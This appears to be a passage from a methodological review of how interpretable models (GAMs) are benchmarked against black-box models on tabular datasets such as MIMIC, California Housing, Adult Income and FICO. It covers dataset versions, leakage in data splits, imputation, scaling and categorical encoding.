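The random forest has the highest score on MIMIC-II, where it beats every GAM by almost two points, and the lowest on MIMIC-III. An author who used only one version could therefore report that the black box beat every GAM or that it lost to all of them, depending on the version. The ranking on MIMIC-II is uncertain because the standard deviations are a little over one point, but the random forest's deficit on MIMIC-III is larger than the standard deviations there, which are between 0.4 and 0.7 points.

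The MIMIC-III table has more than three times as many features as the MIMIC-II table, but most of the scores on it are lower. It has only about 12% more rows, although the release covers four more years. The two tables must therefore differ in more than the release, most likely in the rules for including patients and perhaps in the hours of data used.

The MIMIC-II and MIMIC-III datasets probably share many patients, since MIMIC-III contains all of MIMIC-II. Chang and colleagues count them as two of the eight datasets over which they average each model's rank, so if a model happens to suit patients at the hospital both datasets come from, that advantage would be counted twice in its average.

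### Shared definitions

One solution is for everyone to use the same task definitions. In *HiRID-ICU-Benchmark*, Yèche, Kuznetsova and colleagues (2021) observed that researchers often chose tasks and preprocessing ad hoc for each publication. They worked with clinicians to define several tasks on HiRID, a separate intensive-care database, and released code that builds both the features and the outcomes.

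*Yet Another ICU Benchmark*, or YAIB, extends the idea to several databases, including MIMIC-III, MIMIC-IV and HiRID. It comes with five prediction tasks: death, acute kidney injury, sepsis, kidney function and length of stay. *Towards Self-Supervised Foundation Models for Critical Care Time Series* (2025) describes the two parts of the software. The first translates each database into common clinical concepts, so that "heart rate" means the same thing everywhere, and then selects the patients and labels the outcomes. The second trains and tests the models. The paper adds its own model and a pretraining stage to the second part.

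Using YAIB, its developers found that the database, the rules for selecting patients and the preprocessing have a major effect on performance, often larger than that of the class of model. Similarly, in the rebuilt tables of Johnson and colleagues, the same model gained or lost four points depending on the patients or the outcome, while changing the model usually made a difference of about two.

Another tool, *ACES* (2024), extracts cohorts automatically from a task definition that researchers write in a configuration file. Others can then run the file instead of interpreting a written description. Using either tool would identify a MIMIC table far better than giving only its name. However, both tools limit researchers to what the software can express, and a community that settles on one death-prediction task may tune its models to the quirks of that task.

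### Housing: a ceiling and a coastline

California Housing is much simpler, because the common version is a finished table. The data come from the 1990 US census, and each row describes a block group, an area that typically has 600 to 3,000 residents. The eight features are median income, median house age, population, latitude, longitude, and the average numbers of rooms, bedrooms and occupants per household.

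Papers differ on the units of the Housing target. Radenovic and colleagues say that prices are in hundreds of thousands of dollars, while Agarwal and colleagues say millions. Millions can't be right, because the RMSE of 0.562 for Agarwal and colleagues' NAM would then be $562,000, more than the highest price in the table. In hundreds of thousands, the error is a plausible $56,200.

That highest price is an artefact, because the data records every median above $500,000 as $500,001. This affects 965 rows, or just under 5%. Some of those areas may have had a median of $520,000 and others $900,000, but their target values are the same, so no model can learn the difference in price from them.

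The ceiling is a particular problem for comparisons that include GAMs because it creates an interaction unrelated to the housing market. Suppose a GAM starts from $150,000, adds $250,000 for a high income and adds $200,000 for a good location. It predicts $600,000 for an area with both, which is scored as an error of about $100,000 because recorded prices stop at $500,001. A model with interactions can learn that a good location adds only $100,000 once income is high. A GAM can reduce the error only by flattening one of its curves, which makes its predictions worse for other areas. Some of XGBoost's advantage over GAMs on Housing could therefore come from the way the data was recorded. Scoring the models with and without the 965 rows at the ceiling would show how much, with very little work.

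A second version, popular in teaching and on the data-sharing site Kaggle, has the same 20,640 rows but nine features. It replaces the averages with totals for rooms, bedrooms and households. The bedroom total is missing from 207 rows. This version also adds a categorical feature for the area's position relative to the sea, with values such as "inland", "near bay" and "island".

These changes matter more to a GAM than to a black box. The ocean category directly identifies coastal areas, which a GAM cannot work out from separate curves for latitude and longitude, so it should narrow the gap between GAMs and models with interactions. The totals may widen the gap again, because rooms per household is a ratio of two columns, which boosted trees can approximate but a GAM cannot. Which effect is stronger has to be tested, but if a paper specifies only "California Housing", readers can't tell which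 version its GAM was trained on.

### Income: which rows, columns and threshold

The Adult Income data comes from a 1994 US census survey. Chang and colleagues list 32,561 rows, whereas *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023) lists 48,842. Both are correct, because the public download contains a training file with 32,561 rows and a test file with 16,281, and some researchers join them while others use only the training file. Some also drop rows with missing values, which appear as question marks in the columns for type of employer, occupation and country of origin. This leaves 45,222 rows of the joined table, or 30,162 of the training file.

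The row count is therefore a good indication of what the researchers did. Chang and colleagues ran five-fold cross-validation on 32,561 rows, so they evidently did not use the official test file. Their scores are not directly comparable with scores measured on that file.

Two of the 14 feature columns need attention. One, fnlwgt, is a survey weight. It estimates how many people in the population the row represents, so that statisticians can correct for groups that the survey sampled too heavily or too lightly. The weight describes the survey more than the person, so it is an odd input for predicting income. A GAM that includes it will have a shape function for it, and readers may waste time trying to interpret the curve. The weight could properly be used in scoring, to make the result reflect the whole population rather than just the people in the file.

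The other problem is that education appears twice, once as a category such as "Bachelors" and once as a number from 1 to 16 that encodes the same levels. The duplicate should hardly affect accuracy, but it does affect interpretation, because a GAM can divide the effect of education between the two columns in any proportion without changing its predictions. A reader who looks at only one column's curve could seriously underestimate how much education affects the predictions.

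Chang and colleagues list 14 features for Income, the number in the original file, which suggests that they kept both the weight and the duplicate. But the 14 could describe the file rather than the models' input, as their count for Bikeshare must. They list 16 features for Bikeshare, although the interactions they report point to a model with 11. The original Bikeshare file has 16 columns besides the target, including the numbers of rentals by registered and casual users. Those two add up to the target exactly, so any model that used them would have made almost no errors, and the models in the paper made substantial ones.

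Details like these matter more when the models' scores are close. On Chang and colleagues' Income table, the EBM has an AUROC of 92.7% and XGBoost 92.8%, so a fairly small change in the rows or columns could reverse their order.

The most thorough criticism of the dataset concerns its target. *Retiring Adult* (2021), by Ding and colleagues, traced how the dataset was made, with help from its creators, Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi. The $50,000 threshold was a high income in 1994, at about the 76th percentile in Chang and colleagues' version, where only 24% of the rows exceed it. Ding and colleagues found that it falls at about the 88th percentile for Black people and the 89th for women. A model can therefore be right about most members of these groups by predicting a low income for nearly all of them, which makes its accuracy look better for them than for white men.

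The $50,000 threshold is also arbitrary. Ding and colleagues reconstructed a larger version of the data that keeps incomes in dollars, and found that moving the threshold changed how methods for making models fairer compared with each other. Their study concerned fairness more than interpretability, but the threshold can matter for interpretability comparisons too. The features that separate people above and below $25,000 need not be those that separate people above and below $50,000, so a gap in accuracy between a GAM and XGBoost at one threshold need not hold at another.

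Ding and colleagues also built replacement datasets from much larger and more recent census surveys. Adoption has been slow, partly because researchers want to compare new methods with earlier ones. *A survey on datasets for fairness-aware machine learning* (2021) cites more than forty papers that used the original dataset, and Xiong and colleagues still used it in 2026. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) calls the original part of a de facto benchmark but acknowledges its problems and reports results on both the original and the new data. Reporting both is a reasonable compromise because it lets readers compare the results with earlier papers and check whether a finding holds on better data.

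### FICO: one name, two tasks

The FICO dataset contains anonymised applications for home-equity credit, and two of the running examples use it to predict different things. Agarwal and colleagues predict each applicant's FICO score, a number that lenders use to judge creditworthiness, and report an RMSE of 3.490 for the NAM and 3.345 for XGBoost. Radenovic and colleagues predict whether the applicant will repay within two years, using 10,459 rows and 39 features. This is a yes-or-no task, so the two papers' scores are clearly different measures, but a reader could still count "close to the black box on FICO" as one finding that two papers have confirmed.

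Predicting a FICO score is a different kind of task from predicting repayment. A proprietary formula calculates the score from a person's credit report, so Agarwal and colleagues were in effect testing how well each model could reproduce that formula. Repayment depends on events that no credit report contains, such as a lost job or an illness. If Rudin is right, interpretable models should do relatively well when the outcome is noisy, as repayment is. How well they reproduce a formula is much weaker evidence of how well they would predict defaults.

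### Tables from repositories

Most researchers download tables like Housing and Income from a repository, such as UCI or OpenML, and rely on the information the site provides. *Unreflected Use of Tabular Data Repositories Can Undermine Research Quality* (Tschalzev, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) examines the effects of this habit in two influential collections of OpenML benchmark datasets.

Version numbers cause some of the trouble. On OpenML, a higher number means only that somebody later uploaded a dataset with the same name. The later upload may be a processed copy rather than a correction, and the site doesn't clearly distinguish the two. Tschalzev and colleagues found that one collection contained processed copies of several datasets, including one on crime in Seattle, instead of the originals.

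Other tables contained columns that no model should have used, such as alternative versions of the target. OpenML lets uploaders mark such columns to be ignored, but many have not. Earlier researchers had found three of these target leaks in the same collection, and Tschalzev and colleagues found three more. When they removed the columns and retrained four models (XGBoost, LightGBM and two neural networks), every model scored lower, and the ranking often changed.

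They also tried simple changes that someone familiar with the subject might make after looking at the columns. For example, they added the difference between two dates as a feature in the New York taxi data and treated a column of ordered values as categories in the electricity data. Such changes often improved all the models, and large differences between them often shrank or disappeared.

None of the four models was a GAM, but GAMs may benefit most from this kind of work. A black box can often approximate the difference between two columns, but a GAM generally can't model a curved effect of that difference unless someone supplies it as a feature. Testing an interpretable model on a raw table therefore leaves out the preparation its users would normally do. Rudin makes a similar complaint about comparisons on fixed datasets.

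Tschalzev and colleagues chose their examples to illustrate problems, so their findings do not show how common these problems are. They also did not examine MIMIC, Housing or Income. Still, the collections they did study were built by careful researchers, and many later papers had relied on them. They suggest that OpenML should link each raw dataset to a recommended task that specifies details such as the target, the preprocessing, the splits, the metric and the score of a strong baseline. This would give users a definite starting point, which they could still depart from.

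### What a paper has to state

The cases above suggest a minimum description of a table:

- **The source and release**, such as MIMIC-III v1.4, or the repository's identifier for a downloaded file.
- **The rules for including rows**, in terms that another person could program. Johnson and colleagues found "at least 1 heart rate observation" much more useful than a statement that the study excluded patients with missing data. For MIMIC, the rules should give the minimum age and length of stay and say what happens to repeat stays.
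- **The exact target**, including its units, any threshold or ceiling and, for deaths, the period that counts.
- **The hours of data**, if the features come from records over time.
- **The columns that the models received**, with any that the researchers derived or dropped.
- **The resulting numbers** of rows and features, and the share of positive cases or the mean and spread of a numeric target.

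A written description of the dataset may still be ambiguous. Johnson and colleagues give the example of studies restricted to "medical ICU patients", which could refer to the unit where patients stayed or the team that treated them, and the two do not always coincide. Code removes this ambiguity, and it is especially important for MIMIC because the database's terms of use prevent researchers from simply posting their finished table online. They can instead publish the code that builds the table, along with a checksum, a short string computed from the file that changes if any value does. Anyone with access to the database could then rebuild the table and confirm that it matches.

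## Splitting the data without leaking the answer

Leakage occurs when a model is trained or tuned with information it would not have when used on new cases, which makes its test score misleading. In *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2023) collected 22 critical papers from 17 fields that together found leakage or related errors affecting 294 studies. They consider this a lower bound because most of the critics had read only the studies' text, not their code.

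They distinguish eight types of leakage in three groups:

- **Test rows that influence training.** There may be no separate test set at all, or researchers may preprocess the data or select features using all the rows, or leave copies of the same row on both sides of the split.
- **Features that the model should not have**, such as a stand-in for the outcome.
- **Test rows that do not match the claim.** They may be older than the training rows, depend on them, or come from an unrepresentative sample.

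Leakage can change the ranking of models as well as their scores. Flexible models often gain more from it because the leaked information lies in narrow ranges or combinations of values that simpler models cannot isolate. The most useful check is therefore to remove the suspected leak, rerun every model and see whether the gaps between them change.

### Filling gaps with the answer

The clearest example comes from civil war prediction, where several groups had reported that random forests and boosted trees far outperformed logistic regression. Kapoor and Narayanan searched 124 papers and found 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four of the 12 contained leakage, and these were the only ones that claimed an advantage for complex models.

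In three of the four, the fault lay in imputation, the filling in of missing values with estimates. The study's preprint, *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022), gives AUROCs from rerunning each original analysis and then correcting it:

| Study | Best complex model, original | Best logistic regression, original | Best complex model, corrected | Best logistic regression, corrected |
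|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muchlinski and colleagues (2016) | 0.95 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| Colaresi and Mahmood (2017) | 0.91 | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| Wang (2019) | 0.94 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Muchlinski and colleagues imputed missing values in the training and test rows together, with a procedure that also used the outcome. The imputed values therefore depended partly on whether a war had broken out. The other two studies reused the imputed data.

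One important feature, agricultural exports as a share of a country's economy, was missing from about half the rows in Wang's data. War and peace overlapped considerably among the recorded values, but the imputed values formed two separate peaks, one for each. A random forest can mark off the narrow range around the peace peak and predict peace inside it. Logistic regression can't single out a range in the middle, because its predicted risk can only rise or only fall as the feature increases. A GAM's curve can both rise and fall, so a GAM would probably have gained from this leak too.

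The corrected scores for Muchlinski and colleagues are weak evidence about either kind of model, because over 95% of the values in their test set were missing. The other two corrections are more informative, because only about 17% of the values in those datasets were missing. Kapoor and Narayanan also trained the models in Wang's study on data from before 1988 and tested them on later years. The best logistic regression scored 0.80 and the best complex model 0.77, even though the logistic regressions were designed to explain past wars rather than predict new ones.

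Kapoor and Narayanan confirmed the mechanism with a simulation. They generated 2,000 rows with one feature and a binary outcome, deleted up to 95% of the feature's values, and imputed the training and test rows together. The random forest's measured accuracy rose as they deleted more values, when it should have fallen.

Researchers can expose this kind of leak by fitting every transformation on the training rows alone, applying it unchanged to the test rows, and comparing the new scores with the original scores. This check matters most for transformations that use the outcome, such as target encoding. Readers usually cannot do it without the code, and none of the civil-war errors was detectable from the papers' text.

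### Columns recorded too late

The fourth civil-war study, by Kaufman and colleagues (2019), used features that gave away the outcome, such as other researchers' records of whether a war had begun. Boosted trees were right in 99.0% of cases and logistic regression in 98.7%. After Kapoor and Narayanan removed these features and replaced some others with the previous year's values, the scores fell to 97.4% and 97.2%. Repeating the previous year's outcome was right 97.5% of the time.

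Logistic regression gained almost as much as the boosted trees because a model needs only one weight to use a column that reveals the answer. Such a leak can make interpretable models look more competitive by pushing every score towards the maximum, which leaves little room for a black box to do better. But the leaks in the OpenML tables showed that the effect on the ranking is hard to predict.

Tschalzev and colleagues advise looking closely at any dataset on which every model is nearly perfect. A more direct check is to write down when each value becomes known. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a study that predicted high blood pressure from features that included the use of drugs to treat it. A MIMIC table could contain a similar error if it included treatments that doctors began only once a patient was dying. A GAM makes such errors easier to find, because the column that leaks the answer would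 probably have a suspiciously steep curve.

### The same patient on both sides

Some patients enter intensive care more than once. If a MIMIC table has one row per stay, a random split can put stays from the same patient in both the training and test sets. Kapoor and Narayanan call this sort of overlap "unfortunately common". In one of their examples, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients from tissue images, but tested their model on patients who were also in the training data.

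On MIMIC, the risk of leakage is greatest when a patient returns to intensive care during the same hospital admission. The rows for the two stays then have the same hospital outcome and many similar features. A large set of deep trees, or a nearest-neighbours method, can match the two rows by their combination of age, chronic illness and laboratory values. A GAM is much less able to do this, because many other patients share each individual value.

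The MIMIC-II table in the GAM papers may not have this problem. If it is the Pirracchio cohort, each of its 24,508 rows is a different patient. Chang and colleagues describe their MIMIC-III table too briefly to tell whether it has the problem.

A grouped split tests for leakage by putting all of a patient's stays in the same fold. If XGBoost's lead over the EBM shrinks under a grouped split, some of that lead probably came from having the same patients in the training and test data. Keeping only each patient's first stay also removes the overlap, but the comparison then excludes return visits, for which a hospital would presumably want predictions too.

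### Neighbours on the map

California Housing has a geographical version of the same problem. Radenovic and colleagues trained on 70% of the areas. If they chose those areas at random, almost every test area had close neighbours in the training set. *Cross-Validation for Correlated Data* (2019) points out that some rows even have identical coordinates.

XGBoost can exploit this by splitting repeatedly on latitude and longitude to divide the state into small boxes with their own price levels. A GAM can't combine the two coordinates, but a GA2M with a latitude–longitude term can fit a detailed price map, and so can the NAE. Some of their advantage over GAMs on Housing may therefore come from memorising local prices rather than learning what makes houses expensive.

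Schratz, Muenchow and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of effect directly on a GAM and a black-box model, a random forest, in *Performance evaluation and hyperparameter tuning of statistical and machine-learning models*. They predicted fungal infection in 926 pine trees in the Basque Country from 11 features. They compared random folds with spatial folds, which keep nearby trees together, and repeated the five-fold procedure 100 times. With random folds, the random forest had an AUROC of 0.912 and the GAM 0.875. With spatial folds, the forest fell to 0.699 and the GAM to 0.708. The forest lost its lead under spatial folds, though the remaining difference is too small to show that the GAM is better.

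Even without coordinates, the features included elevation, temperature, rainfall and soil type, which together can nearly identify a place. Deleting latitude and longitude may therefore not stop a flexible model from recognising locations.

In *Residential Price Modeling using Spatially Validated Machine Learning Methods*, Ahmed and Hawkins (2026) modeled house prices using about 19,400 records from Rawalpindi and Islamabad. XGBoost explained 92% or 93% of the variation in log prices on five random test sets, but between 11% and 68% on five test sets from separate areas. The gap shows how much a random split can overstate accuracy. Ahmed and Hawkins compared XGBoost only with random forests, so the result doesn't show whether a GAM would have lost less accuracy.

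Other comparisons have had mixed results. In *Spatial Dependence in the Self-Response* (2026), ordinary linear regression lost almost no accuracy when it was tested on whole regions instead of random folds, while the error of models that use information from neighbouring areas rose by about one percentage point. In *A comparison between geostatistical and machine learning models for spatio-temporal prediction* (2025), a study of air pollution, spatial folds increased every model's error but did not change the conclusions about which models were better. All the models in that check were hybrids with a step that interpolates between nearby sensors, so spatial folds may have reduced their accuracy by similar amounts.

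A serious objection to spatial folds, reported in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling* (2026), is that they force models to extrapolate to unfamiliar conditions and so overstate the error. Whether this objection applies depends on how people will use the model. *Evaluating machine learning models in non-standard settings* (2023) recommends testing on independent areas only if the model will be applied to such areas. A random split is fair if the model will estimate missing prices in a part of Los Angeles where most prices are known, because remembering local prices is useful there, but not if it will value houses in a region with no recorded prices.

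Two studies show how to build a stricter test on California Housing. *Augmenting correlation structures in spatial data using deep generative models* (2019) divides the map into ten folds and, in one version, adds a buffer by removing from the training data any area among the 50 nearest neighbours of a test area. *Boosted Control Functions* (2023) divides the state along the 35th parallel and the 120th meridian, and drops latitude and longitude as features because they do not generally help in unseen regions. In three of its splits, a boosted model designed to cope with changes between training and test data had a lower error than ordinary XGBoost, but the study does not include a GAM. Running XGBoost, an EBM and a GA2M on both random and buffered folds would show how much of the accuracy gap on Housing depends on having neighbours in the training set.

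### Rows from the future

When data drift over time, a random split lets a model train on rows from the same week as the test rows or later, whereas someone using the model would have only past data. In *TabReD*, Rubachev, Kartashev and colleagues (2024) examined 100 datasets from existing benchmarks and found leaks in 11. Another 53 could contain drift, but only 15 datasets had the timestamps needed to split them by date.

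Rubachev and colleagues then assembled eight industrial datasets with timestamps, for tasks such as predicting loan defaults and delivery times. To isolate the effect of the split, they made three time-based splits and three random splits of the same sizes, and trained each model with 15 seeds. The models were XGBoost, two simple neural networks, and a network that looks up similar training rows. XGBoost's lead over the simple networks was smaller on time-based splits than on random ones for six of the eight datasets. The researchers suggest that boosted trees may cope less well with drift, or may do better on random splits by exploiting time-based leakage.

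All four models in that experiment were black boxes. Rubachev and colleagues' main results, which all used time-based splits, also include a linear model. XGBoost beat it on all eight datasets, with an AUROC of 0.867 against the linear model's 0.817 on loan defaults. So a stricter split does not always remove a black box's advantage, at least over a linear model on tables with roughly a hundred to a thousand features. A GAM might have come closer to XGBoost than the linear model did.

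Drift within the table should not affect Housing or Income much, since each comes from a single census or survey. Drift is a greater risk for Bikeshare. Rubachev and colleagues name bike-sharing demand as a task that depends strongly on time but that researchers still split at random. A random split could put 3 pm on a certain day in the training set and 4 pm in the test set, and a flexible model might identify the day from its weather. If Chang and colleagues shuffled the hours, this could partly explain NODE's large lead over the EBM with pairs on Bikeshare. Training on the earlier months and testing on the later ones would show whether NODE still leads.

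### Reusing a published split or making a new one

Reusing a published split keeps scores comparable, stops researchers from picking one that happens to suit the new model, and prevents errors. In seven of the papers that Kapoor and Narayanan collected, problems arose even with standard datasets, often because researchers had no agreed split or metric.

The drawback is that test rows become a less reliable measure of accuracy as they are reused. If researchers repeatedly try designs on the same rows and publish the ones that score well, those designs will partly fit the peculiarities of the rows. This favours new models over old baselines, whose designers had fewer published scores to learn from. Tschalzev and colleagues note that one popular benchmark collection uses splits that had already been available for years. A published split may also be unrepresentative by chance, or random where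 it should have been grouped, spatial or time-based.

Kapoor and Narayanan recommend having a third party keep a secret test set where possible. That can't be done for Housing or Income, because all the answers are already public. Researchers can still report results on the published split for continuity and add several new splits that match the intended use. They should publish the row numbers for the new splits or the code that generates them. They also have to rerun every baseline on the new splits, since scores copied from older papers are comparable only on the old one.

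## Preparing missing values, numbers and categories

Most models accept only complete rows of numbers. Real tables have missing values, such as results for tests nobody ran, columns on very different scales, and categories such as "self-employed". Researchers therefore fill in the missing values, rescale the numbers and encode the categories as numbers before training. Many papers describe these steps in a sentence or two.

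Models do not all need the same data preparation, so giving them all the same prepared table can make a comparison unfair. Rescaling can greatly improve a neural network and make no difference to XGBoost. An encoding that works tolerably for XGBoost can make a column almost useless to a linear model. Scores therefore reflect both the model and its preprocessing, and researchers should choose the preprocessing for each model, as they do its hyperparameters.

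### Missing values and the patients at 332

The MIMIC-II table includes the PF ratio, a measure of how well a patient oxygenates the blood. Doctors usually do not measure it in healthier patients. Chang and colleagues replaced the missing values with the mean, 332, which gave a group of low-risk patients the same value as sicker patients whose measured ratio was about 332.

The EBM and NODE-GAM learned a sharp drop in risk at 332. Splines bend too gradually to fit it, so their curve has a broad dip between about 300 and 600 instead. The test rows contain the same imputed value, so learning the drop improves a model's score. The splines score one point below the EBM on this dataset. Some of that difference may come from the imputation, but nobody has measured how much.

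The drop makes the EBM more accurate but its curve more misleading, because a patient with a measured ratio of 332 gets the low risk of patients who weren't tested. The model would also become less accurate if the hospital started measuring everyone. A person can find this problem by reading the curve, as Chang and colleagues did, but XGBoost could easily have learned the same pattern without anyone noticing.

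A simple remedy is to add a yes-or-no column that records whether the ratio was missing. Even a linear model can then fit a separate term for untested patients, and the curve for the ratio only has to fit the tested ones. If the splines performed as well as the EBM after this change, the imputation would explain why they had done worse.

Billa and colleagues avoided imputation in their comparison of sixteen interpretable methods. They argued that most of these methods cannot handle missing values themselves, and that imputation can distort features and affect some methods more than others. They first dropped every column missing more than 30% of its values, then every remaining row with a missing value. They excluded a dataset if either step removed more than half of it.

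Each approach favours different models:

- **Filling in the mean** favours models that can isolate a single value, such as trees.
- **Deleting incomplete rows** removes that advantage, but it also removes whatever the gaps reveal and changes who is in the data. When Johnson and colleagues kept only MIMIC patients with complete data, XGBoost's AUROC fell by about four points.
- **Leaving the gaps in place** favours models with their own way of handling them. XGBoost, for example, learns at each split which branch to use for rows with a missing value.

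Deletion probably had little effect on Billa and colleagues' results, because most of their datasets had no missing values and the rules excluded only one classification dataset. For the same reason, their results are weak evidence of how the methods would compare on hospital records, where the absence of a value is often informative.

### Rescaling numbers

The average number of people per household in California Housing shows how much the choice of scale can matter. In half of the areas it is between 2.4 and 3.3, but the highest value is 1,243. Three common methods turn this column into very different inputs:

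| People per household | Min-max scaling | Median and quartiles | Quantile transformation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.43 (first quartile) | 0.0014 | −0.46 | −0.67 |
| 2.82 (median) | 0.0017 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.28 (third quartile) | 0.0021 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 1,243 (highest) | 1 | 1,455 | about 5 |

Min-max scaling subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range, so every value falls between 0 and 1. Robust scaling, which Billa and colleagues used for every model, subtracts the median and divides by the distance between the first and third quartiles. The quantile transformation ranks the values and replaces each one with the value at the same rank on a bell curve.

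The choice among the three methods makes almost no difference to trees. A tree only tests whether a value is above a threshold, and all three keep the values in the same order, so the tree can still make the same splits.

Neural networks are more sensitive to scaling because they start from small random weights and are slow to learn functions that change sharply over a short distance. After min-max scaling, a network would need to learn an extremely steep function to separate an area with 2.4 people per household from one with 3.3.

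Min-max scaling only changes a column's units, and a plain linear model compensates by adjusting the weight. But many linear models penalize large weights, and a column squeezed into a tiny range needs a large weight to have much effect. The quantile transformation changes the model itself, because a straight line on the transformed scale is a curve on the original one. A linear baseline trained on quantile-transformed data can therefore fit some curved effects, but its weights no longer give the effect of one more person, dollar or year.

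Splines join short smooth pieces at points called knots. Chang and colleagues used 50 knots per feature. If 50 knots were evenly spaced over household size in California, they would be about 25 people apart, and almost every area would fall within the first piece. The quantile transformation avoids this by spreading the areas out.

In one paper, Radenovic and colleagues applied min-max scaling to Housing, FICO, CoverType and a text dataset, and the quantile transformation to MIMIC-II and seven others, for which they followed earlier papers. The neural models therefore had a less suitable scale on Housing than on MIMIC-II. The EBM is only slightly ahead of the NBM on Housing, so a change of scale might reverse their order. It could also improve the black-box neural network in the same table, which would widen the apparent accuracy gap between interpretable and black-box models.

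Small details of the transformation can matter too. Chang and colleagues found that a normal distribution worked better than a uniform one. They also say that adding a tiny amount of random noise while fitting the transformation is crucial for centring the columns and giving them a similar spread. Someone who reimplemented NODE-GAM from a one-line description would probably leave out the noise.

### Four ways to encode a category

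**One-hot encoding** gives each category its own yes-or-no column. It adds no false information, but it can make a table much wider. The 14 features of Adult Income become more than 100 columns, which raises the number of possible pairs for a GA2M from 91 to over 5,000.

**Ordinal encoding** numbers the categories from 0 upwards. *Robustness of AutoML on Dirty Categorical Data* (2026) points out that this creates an artificial order, since most categories have no natural one. If occupations are numbered alphabetically, a linear model's predicted chance of a high income must rise or fall steadily from administrative work to transport. A tree can divide the list into ranges, though it may need many splits.

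**Target encoding** replaces each category with the average outcome of its training rows. Averages from a few rows are unreliable, so a smoothed version pulls them towards the average of the whole table. Matteucci, Arzamasov and Böhm (2023), in *A benchmark of categorical encoders for binary classification*, describe a common form:

$$\text{code} = \frac{n \cdot \text{mean} + m \cdot \text{prior}}{n + m}$$

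Here n is the number of training rows in the category, "mean" is their average outcome, "prior" is the average outcome of all training rows, and m sets the strength of the smoothing. In Adult Income, about 24% of people earn over $50,000, so the prior is 0.24. Suppose only two people come from a certain country and both earn over $50,000. Without smoothing, the country's code is 1. With m = 10, it is (2 × 1 + 10 × 0.24) / 12, or about 0.37. A country with 2,000 people, half of whom earn over $50,000, keeps a code of almost exactly 0.5.

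**Native handling** leaves the encoding to the model. CatBoost, another library for boosted trees, shuffles the rows and encodes each row's category using only the outcomes of earlier rows in that category. It repeats this several times during training.

Target encoding is the riskiest of the four because it uses the outcome being predicted. If a country has only one training row, its unsmoothed code is that person's own outcome, 0 or 1. The code is therefore always right for such countries in training, and the model learns to rely on it. When the model later sees a new person from the same country, it makes a confident prediction based largely on the first person's outcome.

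Smoothing reduces this problem but does not remove it. With m = 10, a country whose only person in the data is a high earner gets a code of 0.31, and one whose only person is a low earner gets 0.22. A tree that splits between these two values can still recover the labels.

Leaving each row out of its own average does not solve the problem either. Suppose a category has ten rows, four of them positive. For a positive row, three of the other nine are positive, so its code is 0.33. For a negative row, four of the other nine are positive, so its code is 0.44. The code still reveals the outcome, because positive rows now get the lower value. Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues (2026) note in *TabPrep*, a study of automated feature engineering, that earlier work found overfitting with both the plain and the leave-one-out versions.

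They use out-of-fold encoding instead, which divides the training rows into folds and encodes each fold with averages from the others. A person who is the only one from their country then gets the prior, 0.24, whatever they earn. Scikit-learn, a widely used Python library, applies this protection only when a single command both fits the encoder and encodes the training rows, as its official example *Comparing Target Encoder with Other Encoders* warns. Programmers who use separate commands for the two steps get different codes, without the protection.

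These faults usually lower a model's test score, because the model has learned to rely on a column that is less informative for new rows. Including the test rows when computing the averages raises the score instead. *Which Leakage Types Matter?* (2026) found an average AUROC increase of 0.021 over 1,208 datasets with categorical features. Doing the same with ordinal encoding had almost no effect, since its codes contain no outcomes. An error of 0.021 is more than twice the gap on Adult Income discussed below.

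### What the reader of a GAM sees

The encoding also determines what a GAM's plots look like. One-hot encoding gives each occupation its own contribution, which the plot can show as a bar. With ordinal encoding, the plot is a curve over arbitrary numbers. Its peaks and slopes depend on the order in which the occupations were numbered, and its values between those numbers have no meaning.

After target encoding, the horizontal axis shows the share of high earners in each occupation. The curve will usually rise, because occupations with a larger share of high earners tend to get higher predictions. A reader has to look up the code for nurses to find out how the model treats them. Two occupations with the same code must receive the same contribution, even if one has few high earners because its workers are young and the other because it pays badly.

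Tschalzev, Erickson and colleagues point out that a target code is an unadjusted average, so it mixes a category's effect with the effects of everything correlated with it. This is most troubling for a feature such as race, where target encoding replaces each racial group with its share of high earners. An auditor would probably want to know that before reading the curve.

Some encodings are designed to be readable while keeping the compactness of target encoding. *Interpretable vs Learned Encoders for High-Cardinality Fraud Detection* (2026) tests one that sorts categories into a few ordered tiers by their smoothed fraud rates. An auditor can list the categories in each tier, but the model can no longer distinguish between categories in the same tier.

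### How much the encoding matters

Matteucci and colleagues ran the broadest test of encodings, trying 32 encoder configurations on 50 yes-or-no prediction tasks with five kinds of model, four metrics and three approaches to tuning. The best encoding depended heavily on the choice of model, metric and tuning approach. For example, the encoder rankings for decision trees and for support vector machines (models that separate classes with a boundary) had an average correlation of only 0.3, where 1 means identical rankings and about 0 means unrelated ones.

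For logistic regression, four encodings were reliably better than the rest. They include one-hot encoding and weight of evidence, which replaces a category with the log-odds of its average outcome. For decision trees, no encoding was significantly better than all the others. Using ordinal codes throughout a paper could therefore reduce the accuracy of its linear baseline much more than that of its trees, and so exaggerate the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model.

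An earlier study had named a best and a worst encoding for boosted trees on Adult Income. Matteucci and colleagues tested the same setting and found no significant differences, except that dropping the categorical features was worse. This suggests that XGBoost's score on this dataset does not depend much on the encoding. They did not test GAMs or neural networks, so the result does not extend to those models.

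Encoding matters more when a feature has thousands of categories. *Leakage-Safe and Scheduler-Aware Machine Learning for Grid Job Runtime Prediction* (2026) predicts how long computing jobs will run, partly from the identities of users and programs. Tuned CatBoost, which handled the categories natively, explained 23.9% of the variation in running times, compared with 10.7% for the best conventional model, boosted trees with target encoding. The comparison overstates the benefit of native handling if the other models received less tuning.

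The same study shows how an encoding can mislead researchers about the data. A random forest with one-hot encoding did worse with all the features than with the identifiers alone, which suggested that the other features were useless. The researchers repeated the test with CatBoost and concluded that the forest had done worse because of the many sparse columns.

### The gap on Adult Income

The scores on Adult Income look like a clear case of encoding determining the result of a comparison. Most of the AUROCs below come from Chang and colleagues. The other three come from *ProtoNAM* (Xiong, Sinha and Zhang, 2024), which used the same five folds to test a new neural GAM whose curves can jump.

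| Model | Type | Stated encoding | AUROC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | Black box | – | 92.8 |
| EBM | GAM | – | 92.7 |
| NODE-GAM | GAM | Target | 92.7 |
| ProtoNAM | GAM | Ordinal | 92.7 |
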